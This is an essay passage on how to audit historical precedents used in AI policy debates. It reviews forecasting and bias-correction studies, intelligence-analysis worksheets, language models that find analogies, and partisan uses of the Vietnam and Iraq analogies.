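Irrelevant details can steer people towards a precedent. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to respond to an invented international crisis. Each version of the crisis included details that had no bearing on the decision but echoed either the Second World War or the Vietnam War. Refugees escaped in railway boxcars in the Second World War version and in small boats in the Vietnam version. Students who read the Second World War version favoured more forceful intervention. In two companion studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players more highly if the description included an irrelevant comparison with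 a current professional.

Gilovich demonstrated the problem but did not test a remedy. An auditor who asked which step of the mechanism depended on boxcars would find that none did. But the students may not have noticed that the boxcars influenced them, and they couldn't have listed an influence they hadn't noticed.

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong gave people disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a takeover bid, and asked them to choose the most likely outcome from a list. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that the experts did little better. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28 per cent of the high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 per cent of the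 low-confidence ones.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, then gave experts a procedure to follow:

1. List past cases that resemble the conflict.
2. Note how each case is similar and different, and rate its overall similarity.
3. Match the outcome of each case to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict.

An administrator used these answers to derive the forecast.

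| Group | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|
| Experts without a procedure | 32 per cent |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46 per cent |
| Experts who recalled at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one | 60 per cent |

The last group's result is hard to interpret, because experts who can recall several relevant cases may be better forecasters anyway. The main gap is also uncertain. In an early set of Green's results, 45 per cent of 60 solo forecasts from structured analogies were right, and so were about a third of 96 unaided ones. Even if all these forecasts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

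√(0.45 × 0.55 / 60 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 96) ≈ 0.08

A gap of 12 percentage points with a standard error of 8 is suggestive but not conclusive.

Like an audit, the procedure makes people look beyond their first precedent and write down differences. However, it also includes a rating of overall similarity, which an audit avoids. The experiment does not show which step helped. The benefit could have come from recalling a second case or from letting somebody else derive the forecast.

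Students who acted out the conflicts did better still, getting 62 per cent of their forecasts right. Merely thinking about the two sides' roles did not improve accuracy, according to Wharton Magazine.

A later test used questions closer to AI policy. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked experts to predict the results of two government schemes in a European Union country. One offered students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and another 20 used a simplified version of structured analogies in which they made the final forecast themselves. The second group was 8.4 per cent more accurate.

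That gain is small enough that it could be due to who was in each group. A third group of ten experts also began by making unaided forecasts, and these beat the first group's on four of the five questions. The largest improvement, 54.4 per cent, came from a single group of five experts who discussed their analogies, which is very little evidence.

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami also found that analogies helped when 55 people with some expertise made forecasts about a disguised space mission. They cite Armstrong and Green's calculation that structured analogies reduced forecasting errors by an average of 40 per cent across ten comparisons. Those comparisons came from only three studies, and Armstrong and Green had devised the forecasting method themselves.

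### Considering the opposite

Asking somebody to list the differences between a favoured precedent and AI is similar to asking them why a belief they hold might be wrong. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. People usually judge such evidence by whether it supports their side, and telling participants to be fair did not help. The bias largely disappeared when the experimenters told participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

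In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues tested the idea on German car mechanics and dealers. They showed them a used car and mentioned a price that was too high or too low. The price influenced the experts' valuations, but less if the researchers first asked them for reasons it might be wrong.

The length of the list also matters. In a 2002 experiment, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker told people how a historical war had ended and asked them to think of either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten found the actual outcome more inevitable, probably because they struggled to reach ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. An auditor asked for twenty differences could similarly end up trusting the precedent more than one asked for a few.

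A 1970s Israeli study published by the CIA gives another reason to keep lists short. It proposed showing leaders a list of events they hoped for or feared, each with a probability, like the dials in a cockpit. The list had to be as short as possible because people have limited attention.

Other attempts to correct biases have had mixed results. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes a negotiation exercise in which people who had learned about overconfidence became less overconfident and did much better. But the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining others' behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances, became stronger when researchers tried to make people more aware of it.

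Considering the opposite is probably the tested technique most similar to listing differences in an audit. Experiments on it suggest that a few well-chosen objections can reduce bias. But participants were not asked to work out which objections affected the conclusion, which is the harder part of an audit.

### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have used worksheets for this harder task for decades. In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed, an analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and evidence down the side. The analyst marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, ignores evidence that fits all of them equally well, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. An auditor similarly ignores differences that don't affect the mechanism and looks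 for one that breaks it.

The results are discouraging. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the technique reduced people's tendency to favour their first hypothesis, but only among those without professional experience of analysis. Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and colleagues later tested it on 50 intelligence analysts, half of them trained in it. The trained analysts skipped some steps. They were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no set method.

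Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement without changing how anyone reasoned. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. This suggests that several people should audit a precedent independently and combine their estimates. A more elaborate worksheet may not improve a single auditor's judgement.

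Training people to use several past cases has a better record. In forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, volunteers who received about an hour of training were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those who received none. The training taught them to find a class of comparable past events and start from how often the outcome had occurred in it. It also taught other skills, which may explain some of the improvement. Most AI precedents lack such a class. For example, there has been only one nuclear non-proliferation regime.

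### Language models that find precedents

Language models can search far more history than any auditor can remember. *Past Meets Present* (Li, 2024) tested several models on finding past events that resemble a given one. The models did fairly well, and better when they checked their own answers for invented facts and stereotypes.

A search for precedents can miss a good one or accept a bad one. Recall, the share of valid matches that are found, measures the first kind of error, and precision, the share of proposed matches that are valid, measures the second. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) measured both in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* They extended Gick and Holyoak's tumour experiment with two source stories and two business problems, so participants had to work out which story, if either, applied. The participants were 199 people and eight language models,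 which completed 512 trials in total. Some received a hint that an analogy might help.

| With a hint | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.20 to 0.40 | About 1.0 for many models |
| Precision | 0.70 to 0.75 | Close to people's for reasoning models |
| Problems solved | 10 to 30 per cent | 60 to 80 per cent for reasoning models |

If a policy had ten good precedents and these rates applied, a person with a recall of 0.3 and a precision of 0.75 would propose four precedents, three of them good. A model with perfect recall and a precision of 0.7 would propose all ten good ones and about four bad ones. Without a hint, the models were generally less precise than people. The reasoning models' mistakes were also persuasive, because their solutions were coherent even when they didn't fit the problem.

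Sen and colleagues suggest that models should gather candidates and people should choose among them. That fits an audit well, because a model could supply the counterexamples needed for Walton's third question and the features of AI that have no counterpart in the precedent. Chen, Feng and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Recognize Their Own Analogical Hallucinations?* (2025) that measuring a model's uncertainty can help identify invented reasoning. All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models probably make fewer mistakes.

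No study seems to have measured how often models wrongly call a difference critical. Until somebody does, a long list of objections from a model only gives the auditor questions to investigate. Such lists now take almost no effort to produce, which helps anybody who wants to get a precedent dismissed.

### Partisan use

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. When a president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy, the share of people who thought the policy was the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. The experiments measured persuasion, and a misleading analogy may persuade people as well as a sound one.

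The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tested whether officials choose a policy first and then find an analogy to defend it, as some scholars suspect. His 1992 book *Analogies at War* studies the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. Officials used analogies in private as well as in public, which suggests that the analogies did more than justify the policy to the public. The analogy with the Korean War also helps to explain which option they chose. They wanted to stop a communist takeover, as in Korea, but avoided the heaviest attacks on North Vietnam partly because China had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced north.

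In a long memo in October 1964, George Ball argued that the Korean War was a poor precedent for Vietnam. South Korea had a stable government in 1950, and the war there began with a massive invasion across a border. South Vietnam's government was weak, and much of the fighting was against insurgents inside the country. These differences affected whether American troops could succeed, but Ball's colleagues rejected his argument. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy used his own list of differences to dismiss France's defeat in Vietnam as a precedent. Both sides had listed differences, and the government accepted the list that supported the policy it already favoured.

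Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, summarises Khong's finding that analogies help policymakers in six ways. They help them define a situation, judge the stakes, find a response, predict whether it will succeed, decide whether it is moral, and see its dangers. Mumford adds a seventh function, supplying a rationale for an ideology. In the debate over invading Iraq in 2003, supporters compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while opponents predicted another Vietnam. In 2007, President Bush used Vietnam to argue against withdrawing from Iraq, saying that withdrawal would be even more dangerous than it had been in Vietnam because the enemy would follow the Americans home.

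Mumford thinks analogies became far more politicised after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he supports this with examples rather than a count of cases over time. One of his examples is from 1956, when British prime minister Anthony Eden compared Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal to Hitler's early moves.

The Iraq debate also shows the difference between dismissing a precedent and auditing it. When an adviser suggested counter-insurgency methods from Vietnam in 2003, Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, reportedly replied, "This is not Vietnam. This is Iraq!" Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, also rejected the precedent in 2006, but he explained why a particular lesson from Vietnam might not apply. He argued that Vietnam had been a people's war, whereas Iraq was a civil war between communities. Building up a national army, as the United States had done in South Vietnam, could make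 such a war worse if one community thought the army belonged to its enemy.

### Safeguards

The combined procedure requires writing out the mechanism before listing differences. This also protects against padded lists, because anyone who proposes a difference has to say which step of the mechanism it affects.

Some evidence for committing in advance comes from medicine. Researchers who choose their measure of success after seeing the results can nearly always find one that looks good. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease, all funded by an American government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, only 2 of 25 did. Other practices changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

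Settling the mechanism first shifts some of the partisanship to the writing of the mechanism, where critics can add steps to make the lesson seem less likely to hold. Suppose each step has a 90 per cent chance of having a counterpart in AI, independently of the others. A five-step lesson then has a 59 per cent chance of holding (0.9⁵), and a ten-step lesson has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰). Supporters can leave out steps to make the lesson seem more likely to hold. Both sides should therefore have to show, from the history of the precedent, that the outcome would probably have been different without each step they include.

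A supporter and an opponent could also fill in the same sheet separately and compare their answers. This would show what they disagree about but might not change their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

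Measuring agreement shows whether a sheet leaves too much to its users. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of conditions on which two auditors agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose they mark 20 conditions and agree on 14, so p_o is 0.70. If each marks 60 per cent of the conditions as failing, 20 per cent as holding and 20 per cent as unknown, p_e is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. Kappa is then 0.46, which is only moderate agreement, although 70 per cent sounds high.

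Auditors who agree may share a mistake, so high agreement does not prove that they are right. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic research, reports that large models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 agree on historical interpretation significantly more than human annotators do, and suggests that models could make these judgements less subjective. But models that learned from much the same text might repeat the same popular misconception. Agreement between two auditors with opposing aims is better evidence than agreement between two copies of one model.

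### Replacing analogies with direct models

Some people would rather argue about AI without precedents. In a 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that people debating AI risk should use far fewer analogies, such as comparisons between AI and an alien species, instead of looking for better ones. Barnett wants them to rely on specific evidence and explicit models of AI. He accepts that analogies can help to explain an idea, but objects that people often use them as arguments. A vivid comparison can give the impression that somebody has a credible, detailed model of how AI will behave when nobody does, and opponents can usually find an equally vivid comparison that supports the opposite conclusion.

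In the discussion that followed, one reader agreed that analogies are weak evidence and proposed ranking them below both models and reference classes (groups of comparable past cases). The reader thought the difference between an analogy and a reference class was a matter of degree, and that a group of cases deserves more trust if few people dispute that AI belongs in it. The reader also defended exchanging analogies briefly, as long as people then asked where the analogies hold, because this is often a first step towards a model.

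Barnett's objection applies more strongly to comparisons about what AI is like than to lessons about what governments can do. The claim that inspectors could count chips rests on a mechanism that people can check, while "AI is like an alien species" offers no such mechanism. In many cases, direct evidence has already replaced the precedent. For example, researchers can measure how many months open-weight models trail the leading models, and a comparison with uranium adds nothing to that measurement.

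Models of how fast AI could improve itself also rely on precedents. They need a figure for how much harder research becomes as a field advances, which modellers often estimate from earlier technologies. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, for instance, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Using that figure for AI assumes that AI research will get harder in a similar way, even if AI does the research. With an explicit model, a critic can at least change the figure and see how much the result changes.

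Borrowing from precedent is hardest to avoid when predicting what governments will do. Nobody has data on how the United States and China would behave under a treaty limiting AI, since they have never signed one. Any estimate of the chance that either would cheat has to start from earlier treaties or from a general view of how states behave, which itself comes largely from history. The modeller should therefore say which treaties the estimate came from, so that an auditor can check whether the reasons governments kept or broke them apply to AI.
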